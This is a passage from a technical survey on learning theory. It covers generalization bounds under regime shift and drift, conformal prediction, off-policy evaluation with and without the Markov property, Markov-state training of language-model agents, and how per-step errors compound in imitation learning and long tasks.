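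*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Prince Poudel, June 2026) builds a theory on this identity. It uses a Markov chain that switches between a calm regime and a crisis regime, which correspond to ordinary and unusual cases. If the error rates in the two regimes are unknown, Poudel replaces their difference with D + J, computed between the regimes. The penalty is then D + J multiplied by the absolute change in the share of crises.

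Because Poudel's bound uses an absolute value, it doesn't distinguish deployment data that are easier than the training data from data that are harder. The bound concerns the next step when the present regime is calm. If regimes tend to persist and the training data contain crises in their long-run proportion, a crisis is less likely at the next step than in the training data. If crises are also the harder cases, the expected error is lower than in the training data, but the bound still adds a penalty. A penalty makes more sense for a longer deployment, during which the share of crises may rise.

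Poudel also proves a lower bound for training data that contain no crises. Suppose 40% of crisis cases have a feature that calm cases never have. In one world the correct label for these cases is always "yes", and in another it is always "no". The training data look the same in both worlds, so any learning method must be wrong on at least half of these cases, on average, in one of them. If crises make up 20% of deployment, the method's error rate in that world is at least 0.2 × 0.4 × ½, or 4 percentage points, above the best achievable, however many calm cases it was trained on. Once the training data include some crises, the unavoidable excess shrinks as the effective sample size grows. It can't shrink in the earlier example, where the log comes from only the better of two regimes.

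Poudel's empirical test used daily prices of ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. A statistical model labelled each day calm or crisis from returns and volatility. Five types of classifier were trained on eight years of data to predict whether the index would rise or fall the next day, then tested on the following two years. Across 84 such windows, the rank correlation between the penalty and the size of the gap in error was 0.729 when Poudel computed the penalty using the share of crisis days in the test period. When he used only the training data, the correlation was 0.084, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The classifier that distinguished calm days from crisis days was almost perfect, so the correlation fell because the share of crisis days in the test period was unknown.

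Even the 0.729 overstates how well the penalty explains failures. To calculate the "realised gap" in this test, Poudel took the error rates for calm and crisis days from the deployment window, weighted them by the old mix and then by the new one, and compared the results. The gap therefore doesn't compare training error with error in use. By the identity, it equals the change in mix times the difference between the calm and crisis error rates. The penalty is the same change in mix times a nearly constant D, so the gap and the penalty would be correlated even if D explained nothing.

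### Sets of plausible distributions

A company that can't forecast the mix of cases may still be able to give a range for it. If unusual cases will make up between 5% and 20% of the total, the error rate is highest at one end of that range, and the company can report a worst-case error rate of 5%, or 7.3% with the sampling margin.

Cuzzolin generalises this idea by assuming that the training and deployment distributions both belong to one convex set, which contains every mixture of its members. He sketches a guarantee for the worst distribution in the set but doesn't complete it. He starts from the classical proof for a finite class that contains a perfect model, where the learner always reaches zero training error. If that model is perfect for only one distribution in the set and the data come from another, the training error may be above zero, which the proof doesn't cover.

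He proposes two fixes. The first assumes that the data come from the distribution for which the perfect model exists. The second assumes that every distribution in the set has its own perfect model. This second assumption is strong because the set is convex, and a model that is perfect for a mixture must be perfect for every component of the mixture. If the set consists of the mixtures of finitely many distributions, a single model must therefore be perfect for all of them. Even then, a learner may not find that model, since it can't tell from calm days' data which of two models is right in a crisis.

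The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends dividing test data into scenarios, assigning each a severity of harm, and requiring a model to keep its risk (here, probability times harm) below a tolerance across a range of scenario mixes. According to the report, a single model built to withstand every mix may be extremely conservative and perform poorly, and systems that adapt or switch models as conditions change should perform better.

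### Gradual drift

When the distribution changes a little with every case, old cases become less relevant. Kuznetsov and Mohri bound the expected loss on the next case, given everything observed so far, by the sum of a weighted average of past losses, a margin and a discrepancy term. The discrepancy is the largest amount, over all models in the class, by which the expected loss on the next case exceeds the weighted average of the expected losses on past cases. Their proof does not assume mixing, because it uses martingale differences, as the token bounds for language models do. The discrepancy accounts for the step from past contexts to the next one, which the token bounds leave out.

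For one fixed classifier, the discrepancy is the change in its expected error, so drift in features that don't affect its errors doesn't add to it. Suppose the company's cases are independent and it knows that the error rate changes by at most 4 percentage points per 10,000 cases. If it uses all 10,000, the margin is 1.2 points. The average case is 5,000 steps old, so the allowance for drift is 2.0 points and the total is 3.2. If it uses only the latest 4,500, the margin rises to 1.8 points but the allowance falls to 0.9, so the total is 2.7.

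No equally weighted window can bring the total below 2.7 points, even if the log goes back ten million cases. The total grows with the cube root of the drift rate, so the drift would have to be eight times slower to halve it. In 1996, Barve and Long proved a lower bound with the same cube root for learning a classifier from independent cases whose distribution drifts.

The company still needs a basis for its figure of 4 points. Kuznetsov and Mohri split the discrepancy into two parts. The first compares the most recent cases with older ones, and the company can estimate it from the data. The second compares the next case with the most recent ones, and the company has to assume it is small because nobody has seen the next case. According to *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (2015), most earlier work on drift required the analyst to know the size of every change or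 an upper limit on all of them.

If the data are also dependent, the dependence and the difference between training and deployment data affect the bound separately. In Kuznetsov and Mohri's 2017 paper, the mixing coefficients are subtracted from the allowed failure probability, as in the blocking method, and the discrepancy is added to the error bound.

### Prediction intervals under drift and dependence

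Conformal prediction gives a range of answers for each new case instead of a limit on the average error. Suppose the company wants to predict an interval that contains the true duration of a case 90% of the time. It applies a fixed model to 999 past cases, sorts the absolute errors and takes the 900th smallest. The interval is the new prediction plus or minus that amount. If the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900.

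*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss of coverage when exchangeability fails. Swapping the new case with a past case can change the distribution of the whole sequence. The loss is at most the average size of this change over all past cases, measured in total variation. If the cases are independent, the loss is at most twice the average total variation distance between a past case's distribution and the new case's.

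The company can weight the average to discount old cases. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per case. With 10,000 equally weighted cases, the average distance may be 0.5, and the bound allows a loss of 100 points. If each case instead gets 1% less weight than the one after it, the loss is at most 2 points. After an abrupt change and k new cases, the same weights limit the loss to 0.99ᵏ, or about 5 points after 300 cases. However, the interval is then based mostly on roughly the latest 100 cases and is usually wider. The company also has to fix the weights before it sees the data.

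Barber and colleagues tested this on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states in the late 1990s, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2%, and the same method on a shuffled copy of the data covered 89.9%. Decaying weights raised coverage on the unshuffled data to 89.0%. When the prediction model also gave more weight to recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than those from ordinary conformal prediction. Shuffling removes both dependence and drift, so comparing the shuffled and unshuffled results can't by itself show which caused the shortfall. But most of the shortfall occurred in the middle of the period, when transfers were noisier, which suggests drift. Coverage was lower still under a geographic shift. In a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election trained on counties in the Eastern time zone, ordinary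 conformal intervals covered only 74.3% of the other counties.

The swapping argument is too pessimistic about dependence without drift. In a series where each value is close to the one before, moving a single value to another place is conspicuous, so the distances are large even though conformal intervals often work well on such data. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why they work. Their proof exchanges long blocks instead of single cases and drops τ cases to separate them, which hardly changes the 900th smallest error. For a stationary process and a fixed model that uses only the current input, the loss of coverage is at most

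τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

for whichever τ makes this smallest. With the mixing coefficients of the two-state chain at λ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.5 points for 10,000 cases and 0.01 points for a million. An earlier bound by Oliveira and colleagues had √(τ/n) as its first term, which is about 6 points at 10,000 cases. Barber and Pananjady also construct stationary processes that lose at least 22% of what their bound allows at 90% coverage, so it can't be improved by much.

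The loss of coverage is far smaller than the effect of the same dependence on the company's error limit, which rose from 3.2% to 7.3%. Coverage falls less because it is an average over all the logs the company might have collected, so logs that give wide intervals make up for logs that give narrow ones. The error limit has to hold for 95% of those logs individually.

These results use a fixed batch of past data. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) distinguishes them from online methods, which widen or narrow their intervals as outcomes come in. A later section covers guarantees for online methods.

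### Models that change the data they later meet

Sometimes deployment causes the shift. Once a bank scores loan applications, applicants learn what raises the score, and fraudsters learn which orders get past a fraud filter. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. In their framework, the data distribution is a function of the deployed model, so the relevant risk is the model's expected loss on the data its deployment produces.

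The usual response is to retrain on the new data, but deploying the retrained model changes the data again. Suppose a filter blocks orders above a cut-off c, and after people have reacted to it the best cut-off is 50 + 0.5c. Starting from 60, retraining moves the cut-off to 80, 90, 95 and eventually towards 100. If people reacted more strongly, so that the best cut-off was 50 + 1.2c, each retraining would move the cut-off further than the last, so it would never settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if changes in the model change the data little enough, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

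The model that retraining converges to is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce easier data and have a lower risk. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the two models are close when the data depend only weakly on the deployed model.

Data logged before deployment don't show how people will react to the classifier, so a bound computed from them needs a shift penalty that covers those reactions. The company could instead run a trial and test the classifier on labelled cases collected after people have adjusted to it. The bound for one fixed model then applies without a shift penalty, provided that people outside the trial later react the same way and the company doesn't change the model after the test. People who keep searching for inputs that defeat the classifier may never stop adjusting, and guarantees against them need a different kind of proof.

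## What the Markov property buys in sequential decisions

So far the company's classifier has made one decision per case. Suppose the company replaces it with a system that handles a case in several steps, such as requesting documents and running checks. Each decision now affects what the system observes next, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every step. If the Markov property holds, using it can exponentially reduce the amount of data needed.

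A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a sequential decision task. At step t the system is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ, receives reward rₜ and moves to a new state. The distributions of the reward and the new state depend only on the present state and action. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the system receives only an observation whose distribution depends on the hidden state. The states still obey the Markov property, but the observations usually don't, so earlier observations can help the system choose an action.

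### Judging a new policy from old logs

Suppose the company has logs of 10,000 cases, or episodes, in which the system chose between two actions at every step by tossing a coin. The company wants to use these logs to evaluate a new policy with fixed rules without deploying it, a task called off-policy evaluation.

If the whole history may matter, we can tell from an episode what the new policy would have achieved only if every logged action matches the new policy's choice. Over 10 steps, that happens with probability 1/1,024, so about 10 of the 10,000 episodes match. These are a fair sample of the new policy's episodes because the coin tosses don't depend on the case. However, Hoeffding's margin for a success rate measured on 10 episodes is 39 percentage points. Over 20 steps, the chance of a match is about one in a million, and there is a 99% chance that the log contains no match.

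Importance sampling extends this idea to policies that choose at random. It multiplies each reward by a weight

Wₜ = product, over steps 1 to t, of (new policy's probability of the logged action) / (old policy's probability of it)

In the company's log, a 10-step match has a weight of 1,024 and every other episode has a weight of zero. The weighted average is unbiased, but its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps, a problem known as the curse of horizon. The variance grows more slowly if the policies are similar. If the old policy had agreed with the new one 95% of the time, about 3,600 of the 10,000 episodes would match over 20 steps.

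### Reweighting single steps

Under the Markov property, it doesn't matter how a case reached its present state. The company can therefore learn from every single decision that matches the new policy, which is about 5,000 decisions at each step, and chain the results together. This amounts to replacing Wₜ with a weight for the present state and action alone:

wₜ = P(sₜ, aₜ under the new policy) / P(sₜ, aₜ under the old policy)

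*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) proves lower bounds on the variance of any unbiased estimate when there are finitely many states and actions. If the state is the whole history, the bound contains the squares of the weights Wₜ. If different histories can lead to the same state, it instead contains the squares of wₜ, which are never larger on average.

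A better model cannot reduce the variance below the first bound. Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction of the new policy's value and adds weighted corrections for the prediction's errors. Good predictions reduce the variance, but even perfect ones only bring it down to the bound. The remaining variance comes from the randomness of the process itself.

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, extended these results to continuous states. With N episodes and N large, the smallest achievable squared error is 1/N times

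variance of the starting state's value + sum over t of E[ weight² × variance of (rₜ + value of the remaining steps) ]

where the weight is Wₜ without the Markov property and wₜ with it, and the inner variance is taken given the history or the present state and action, respectively.

Suppose each step of the company's task succeeds half the time, whatever the system does, and the actions don't affect which states come next. The evaluator knows neither fact. The reward is the number of successful steps. The table gives the smallest achievable standard error for 10,000 episodes.

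| Steps in the task | With the Markov property | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 steps | 0.23 steps |
| 20 | 0.03 steps | 7.2 steps |

An error of 7.2 successful steps out of 20 makes the estimate useless. The process is Markov in both columns, but a method that would also work for non-Markov processes gives the larger error. In general, the sum without the Markov property grows at least as fast as exp(dH), where d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' choices at one step. Here d is ln 2, so the sum grows as 2ᴴ.

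The Markov bound grows only polynomially in H, but it requires coverage. Kallus and Uehara assume that wₜ never exceeds some constant, so the old policy must have reached every relevant state and action reasonably often. Suppose the new policy's last state can be reached only by taking the right action at every earlier step. A random old policy would reach that state and take the right action there about once in a million episodes. In that state, wₜ equals Wₜ and the Markov property doesn't help, because it helps only when many histories lead to the same state.

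Jiang and Li nevertheless present the result without the Markov property first, because "every assumption made in evaluation decreases the credibility of the value estimate". Their caution is reasonable for short tasks, where enough logged episodes match the new policy's actions. For a 20-step task with logs of random actions, an evaluator who doesn't assume the Markov property gets no usable estimate, and in practice has to either defend the assumption or collect data with the new policy.

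### Continuing tasks

When a system runs without a natural end, its designers often multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare three assumptions for N logs of T steps each. The last column gives the standard error of the discounted success rate in the company's example, calculated from their formulas with γ = 0.9 and 10 logs of 1,000 steps.

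| Assumption | Squared error shrinks as | Coverage condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History may matter | 1/N | Wₜ grows more slowly than 1/γᵗ | No finite bound |
| Markov, but the rules may change over time | 1/N | wₜ grows more slowly than 1/γᵗ | 5.1 points |
| Markov with fixed rules | 1/(NT) | The ratio of state frequencies stays bounded, and the process mixes | 0.7 points |

The first row has no finite bound because E[Wₜ²] doubles at every step while the squared discount is multiplied by only 0.81. For this pair of policies, the sum diverges once γ reaches about 0.71.

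Fixed rules allow the company to pool all 10,000 steps, so even a single long log can be enough. The dependence between steps doesn't multiply the leading error term, for the same reason as in a well-specified regression. The estimator averages weighted copies of

reward + γ × value of the next state − predicted value of the present state and action

and, if the prediction is correct, this quantity is a martingale difference. If the process has hidden memory, the past helps to predict it and the argument fails.

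### Learning a policy

The company might also want to find a good policy by trial and error. If the total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the best algorithms for a finite MDP need on the order of MHK/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best policy's. Here M is the number of states per step, H is the number of steps and K is the number of actions. For 10 states, 20 steps, 2 actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 40,000 episodes.

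Partial observation can make the same task infeasible. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved that some POMDPs with only 2H hidden states require on the order of Kᴴ/ε² episodes. With the company's numbers, that is about 100 million episodes, and each additional step doubles the total.

A combination lock shows how much harder learning can be when the state is hidden. Only one of 2²⁰ action sequences is correct. At every step the hidden state is either "all actions right so far" or "at least one wrong", and both produce the same observation. The final reward is more likely after the correct sequence, but only by a small amount ε. The learner gets no earlier feedback, so it has to try each sequence often enough to detect that difference. If it could see the states, a few dozen episodes would be enough to learn how actions change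 the state, and roughly 1/ε² more would show which end state is better.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that neither of two natural remedies removes the exponential lower bound by itself. The first is to require the learner only to match the best policy that uses the latest observation alone. The second is to give the learner a list of candidate value functions that includes the correct one.

The two remedies work together if state transitions are deterministic. Suppose the correct value function is on the list and depends only on the current observation and action. Their algorithm then needs on the order of

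MK²H⁶/ε³ × log(number of candidate functions)

episodes, however many different observations there are. A robot whose camera image always reveals its location meets the condition, even if it never sees the same image twice. The exponent of 6 makes this guarantee weak for short tasks. With the company's numbers, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, it beats 2ᴴ/ε² only beyond 40 steps. The algorithm also has to go through the whole list of candidates, which may be computationally infeasible.

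### Observations that reveal enough

A learner can also succeed when a single observation doesn't identify the state. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) proves that polynomially many episodes are enough for "weakly revealing" POMDPs. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) extends the theory to several interacting agents and explains that "weakly revealing" means no two different mixtures of hidden states produce the same distribution of observations.

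Suppose the combination lock had a lamp that shines green 60% of the time while all actions have been right and 40% of the time after a mistake. One flash is weak evidence, but across many episodes the lamp is green in a fraction 0.4 + 0.2p of them, where p is the fraction still on the right path. The learner can estimate p by repeating the same actions, and so discover good actions one step at a time instead of waiting for the final reward.

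The theory measures how revealing the observations are by α, the smallest singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities. Here α is 0.2. For the original lock it is zero, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The number of episodes needed grows as a polynomial in 1/α, so a lamp with probabilities of 51% and 49% would satisfy the condition but could still require far more data.

If there are more hidden states than observations, a single observation cannot be revealing in this sense, but a sequence of m observations may be. The number of episodes needed then grows exponentially in m, but not in H. *GEC* (2022) later gave one analysis that covers both ordinary MDPs and these m-step POMDPs.

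### Adding memory to the state

Putting past observations into the state, the earlier remedy for a missing Markov property, takes more data. With 10 possible observations per step, a state that holds the last three has 1,000 possible values. Including the two actions taken between them raises this to 4,000. The company's 10,000 episodes provide an average of 500 examples of each state-action pair at each step when the state is just the latest observation, but about one when there are 4,000 states.

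Memory also worsens coverage, because the old policy must have taken the same recent actions as the new one. In the 20-step example, the smallest achievable standard error rises from 0.03 successful steps to 0.06 with three observations in the state and 0.55 with ten. With the entire history, it is 7.2 again because wₜ then equals Wₜ, as Kallus and Uehara point out.

In some tasks, as in much real text, no window of recent observations is long enough to serve as a Markov state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the belief state is an exact solution. It gives the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far, and it is always Markov. With two hidden states, it is a single number. But the analyst needs a correct model of the process to compute it.

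### When the state leaves something out

Suppose the system first asks the customer for an invoice or a receipt, then reads the document with either invoice software or receipt software. The reading succeeds 90% of the time if the software matches the document and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The system chose each action by coin toss, and the log records the state before the second action only as "document received". The company wants to evaluate a policy that always asks for an invoice and uses the invoice software.

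Its true success rate is 90%. A method that treats "document received" as a Markov state averages over all episodes with the invoice software, and half of those documents were receipts:

½ × 90% + ½ × 10% = 50%

With 10,000 episodes, the standard error of this estimate is 0.7 points, so the company would report a precise but wrong figure. More episodes would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate. The method also estimates a 50% success rate for a policy that asks for an invoice and then uses the receipt software, but that policy succeeds only 10% of the time.

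Importance sampling with the full history uses the 2,500 matching episodes and gives about 90%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Over two steps, avoiding the Markov assumption barely increases the standard error. Adding the first action to the state would also remove the bias. A test of the Markov property would detect that the first action helps to predict the outcome.

If the logs come from human decisions instead of coin tosses, staff may have acted on information that nobody recorded. The importance weights are then wrong too, so using the full recorded history doesn't remove the bias. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) addresses this problem with "bridge functions", which use observed quantities in place of the hidden state. Its estimator reaches the lowest possible variance for large samples only if the bridge functions are unique. The company would also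 have to argue that its records contain suitable substitutes for the hidden state.

### Language models trained on states instead of histories

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), they usually give it everything it has written so far. The process is then Markov only because the state is the entire history. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) replaces that history with a compact state.

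The paper's simplest experiment uses a visible combination lock with 10 positions, where a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. A small neural network that received the current position learned the sequence within 30,000 steps. A network that received the list of past actions instead had still not learned it after 800,000 steps.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on three kinds of grid puzzle in which the board is an exact Markov state. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved the puzzle. The harder puzzles usually needed more steps than the training puzzles.

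| What the model receives | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki | Harder Sudoku | Harder Sokoban | Harder Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First board and all actions | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All boards and all actions | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 | 71.2 | 30.2 | 16.9 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 31.6 | 42.6 |

The middle row separates two effects. On Sokoban, seeing the boards raised the success rate by 55 points, and removing the history added another 19. So most of the gain came from not having to work out the current board from a list of moves. The smaller gain is closer to what the theory describes, because a model that sees only the board treats all histories leading to it the same way. Yuan and Xie found that this mattered little when they trained models only on worked examples, without reinforcement learning.

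The experiment also, unusually, required the models to output each action without written reasoning, because a model that writes out its reasoning often tracks the board in that text. The results therefore don't show how much an ordinary reasoning model would gain.

Yuan and Xie's theory replaces a ratio over whole action sequences with a ratio over states and actions, just as wₜ replaces Wₜ, but their guarantee then includes a penalty because the state may be wrong. If the program that updates the state makes a mistake with probability at most ε at each step, the penalty is 2H³ε, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, an ε of 1% gives a penalty of 160, although the total reward can't exceed 20. Keeping the penalty below 1 would require fewer than one mistake in 16,000 updates. The formula is pessimistic, since at least 80% of 20-step episodes would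 contain no mistake at ε = 1%, but it shows why the method suits puzzles with exact rules.

### Agents that write their own state

For most tasks nobody can specify the state in advance, so developers train the model to write it. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) presents Delethink, a method that divides a model's reasoning into chunks of 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, it deletes everything except the question, a short opening passage and roughly the last 4,000 tokens. The model learns to write whatever it will need later into the part that Delethink keeps.

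A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to reason in this way for up to 24,000 tokens, matched or exceeded the same model trained with its full reasoning in view on mathematics competitions. It did about as well or slightly better on science and programming questions. It kept improving when allowed up to 128,000 tokens, whereas the other model stopped improving near its training limit.

Reasoning in fixed-length chunks reduces the computation needed for training, but not the number of training examples. The computation needed to attend to the full history grows with the square of its length, whereas with chunks the total grows in proportion to the length. At 24,000 tokens the difference was modest, with each training step taking 215 seconds instead of 249. For reasoning that averages about 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months instead of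 27 on one Nvidia H100 chip.

A state can be too small to hold the information that later steps need. Training Delethink with 2,000-token chunks gave lower accuracy throughout than training with longer chunks. Two larger models with no Delethink training did about as well with truncated histories as with full ones on 7×7 crosswords, but worse on 14×14 crosswords, where the words already found may not fit in the text that is kept.

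Several agents that use outside tools follow the same principle. *MEM1* (2025) trains an agent to merge each new result into one internal summary and deletes the rest. *IterResearch* (2025) rebuilds a research agent's workspace at each step from the question, a running report and the latest tool result. *MarkovSim* (2026), built for scientific simulations, stores progress on disk in a fixed format and resets the agent's context between stages. The context stayed bounded in every run, however long the task.

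A bounded context makes the agent's behaviour depend only on its summary, but it doesn't make the summary sufficient for the task, as the theorems require. In the invoice example, the method was wrong because it used only the latest state, which left out the document type. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) warns that compressing an agent's context can silently erase constraints as well as facts.

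Comparing a compressed agent with one that sees the full history is only a partial check, because a long history can lower performance, as it did in the puzzles. A more direct test is to state a constraint at the start, such as a spending limit, and count how often the agent has lost it after 1, 5 and 20 resets. If the agent independently has a 1% chance of losing the constraint at each reset, it will have lost it in 18% of tasks after 20 resets.

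## From error per step to failure over a long task

The 18% figure for lost constraints is correct only if the resets are independent. Deployers also assume independence when they multiply out an error rate per step to get a failure rate for a whole task. With a 1% error rate and 100 independent steps, about 37% of tasks contain no error (0.99¹⁰⁰). If errors are dependent, the same 1% rate can give a very different result.

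### One error rate, many success rates

Suppose a task fails if any of its 100 steps goes wrong. In every row below, each step goes wrong in 1% of tasks.

| Pattern of errors | Tasks without an error |
|---|---|
| Exactly one error in every task, at a random step | 0% |
| Independent errors | 37% |
| 2% per step in half the tasks, none in the other half | 57% |
| Errors at every step in 1% of tasks, none in the rest | 99% |

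The top and bottom rows are the extremes. The union bound limits the chance of an error to 100 × 1% = 100%, which rules nothing out. At least 1% of tasks must fail, because 1% fail at the first step.

If tasks differ in difficulty but the errors within each task are independent, calculating the success rate from the average error rate per step always underestimates it. In the third row, doubling the error rate on the hard tasks lowers their success rate from 37% to 13%, while removing the errors from the easy tasks raises theirs from 37% to 100%.

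*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite, that positively correlated errors push success below the independent prediction. A two-step task is a counterexample. If each step has error rate ε and the two errors have covariance c, both steps succeed with probability (1 − ε)² + c, which is above the independent prediction when c is positive. The paper is right that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of errors, but here the variance grows because zero errors and two errors both become more likely.

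Errors can also be dependent because one error causes the next. If any error fails the task, this doesn't change the chance of failure, which depends only on the error rate on clean histories, meaning those without an earlier error. It does matter when a task can succeed despite a few errors. In the two-state chain used earlier, the error rate is 1% after a correct step and 51% after a wrong one. A company that measured the 1% and assumed independence would expect 98% of 100-step tasks to have at most three errors, but only 79% do. If it instead used the long-run rate of 2% and assumed independence, it would expect 13% of tasks to have no errors, when the true share is 37%.

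### Learning by imitation

Errors that cause further errors are well studied in systems that learn by copying an expert. In a Markov decision process, each action affects the next state, so the learner's mistakes change the states it meets. For example, a driving system trained on a careful driver has seen few examples of a car near the edge of the road. One steering mistake can take it there, where it is more likely to make another.

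Let ε be the learner's error rate on the states the expert visits, and let the loss at each of T steps be between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the learner's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The learner leaves the expert's path with probability at most Tε, and its loss may then be 1 at every remaining step. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε, or 0.1.

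Some problems come close to the worse figure. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for a sequence predictor that is trained on the correct previous output but has to use its own previous output in practice. With the same ε and T, the predictor makes 4.7 mistakes on average.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. It runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. If the resulting policy has error rate ε on the states that it visits itself, its extra cost is at most

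uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the limit grows in proportion to T. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T and corrective data don't improve the bound.

Comparing 10 with 0.1 is a little unfair because ε has two meanings. It is the error rate on the expert's states in T²ε and on the learner's states in uTε. The learner's states include unfamiliar ones and are usually harder, so a company can't obtain the smaller limit by putting an error rate measured on the expert's states into uTε.

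### What changed in 2024

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a learner can often avoid the T² growth without corrective data. They studied behaviour cloning, which is plain supervised training on the expert's actions, with the logarithmic loss used to train language models.

Their proof follows the chance that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a task, instead of the average error rate per step. For a deterministic expert, this chance is the same whichever of them is in control, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. The proof can therefore switch from the expert's states to the learner's without an extra factor of T. With n demonstrations and M candidate policies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

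expert's expected reward − learner's expected reward ≤ 8R ln(2M/δ)/n

where R is the largest possible total reward. Suppose a successful task earns 1 and a failed one 0. With 10,000 demonstrations, 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the learner's success rate is at most 0.85 points below the expert's, whether the task has ten steps or a thousand. The older analysis gives about 10 points for 100 steps, ignoring constants. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the limit grows in proportion to T instead of T².

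Ross and Bagnell's theorem still holds, and for a known ε, the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the task can be as large as Tε. Foster and colleagues instead improved the guarantee obtained from n demonstrations.

It has three main conditions:

- The expert's policy must be among the candidates.
- The steps must share parameters, as they do in a transformer. If the learner needs a separate policy for every step, ln M grows with T and the extra factor returns.
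- The expert must be deterministic. If the expert acts at random, the error generally shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and with rewards at every step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as T².

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert didn't grow with the length of the task. The results for generating text were similar but less clear.

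### Continuous actions

These results apply only if the learner matches the expert's action exactly most of the time. A learner can do that when the action is a word or a chess move, but it almost never gets a continuous action, such as a steering angle, exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the continuous case. For example, if each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, the deviation is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

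This happens even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would fail to imitate the expert. A smooth, deterministic learner that imitates well enough therefore destabilises one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning produced larger errors than random actions.

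More flexible policies can avoid this result. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies, which generate actions by a random process, did better, and better still when they committed to several actions at a time (action chunking). Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent the exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only by observing the expert can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

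Language models choose among discrete tokens, so the exponential result doesn't apply to them directly.

### Must language models fail at long tasks?

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that a model that gets each step right with probability p gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ, which shrinks exponentially as t grows. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this argument assumes every step has the same independent chance of success and the model never corrects a mistake.

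Even under these assumptions, the conclusion depends on how close p is to 1. The task length at which success falls to 50% is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps for p = 99% and 693 for p = 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible. In 2025, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were independent, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

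Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. When the models answered without written reasoning, their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as this share rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate after a long, error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, the result is evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, not just that hard tasks produce many errors.

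Even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, fewer than half of the runs were still free of errors by turn 15. Self-conditioning can't explain this, because the share of error-free runs depends only on how often the model errs when its history contains no mistakes. That error rate must have averaged at least 4.5% per turn.

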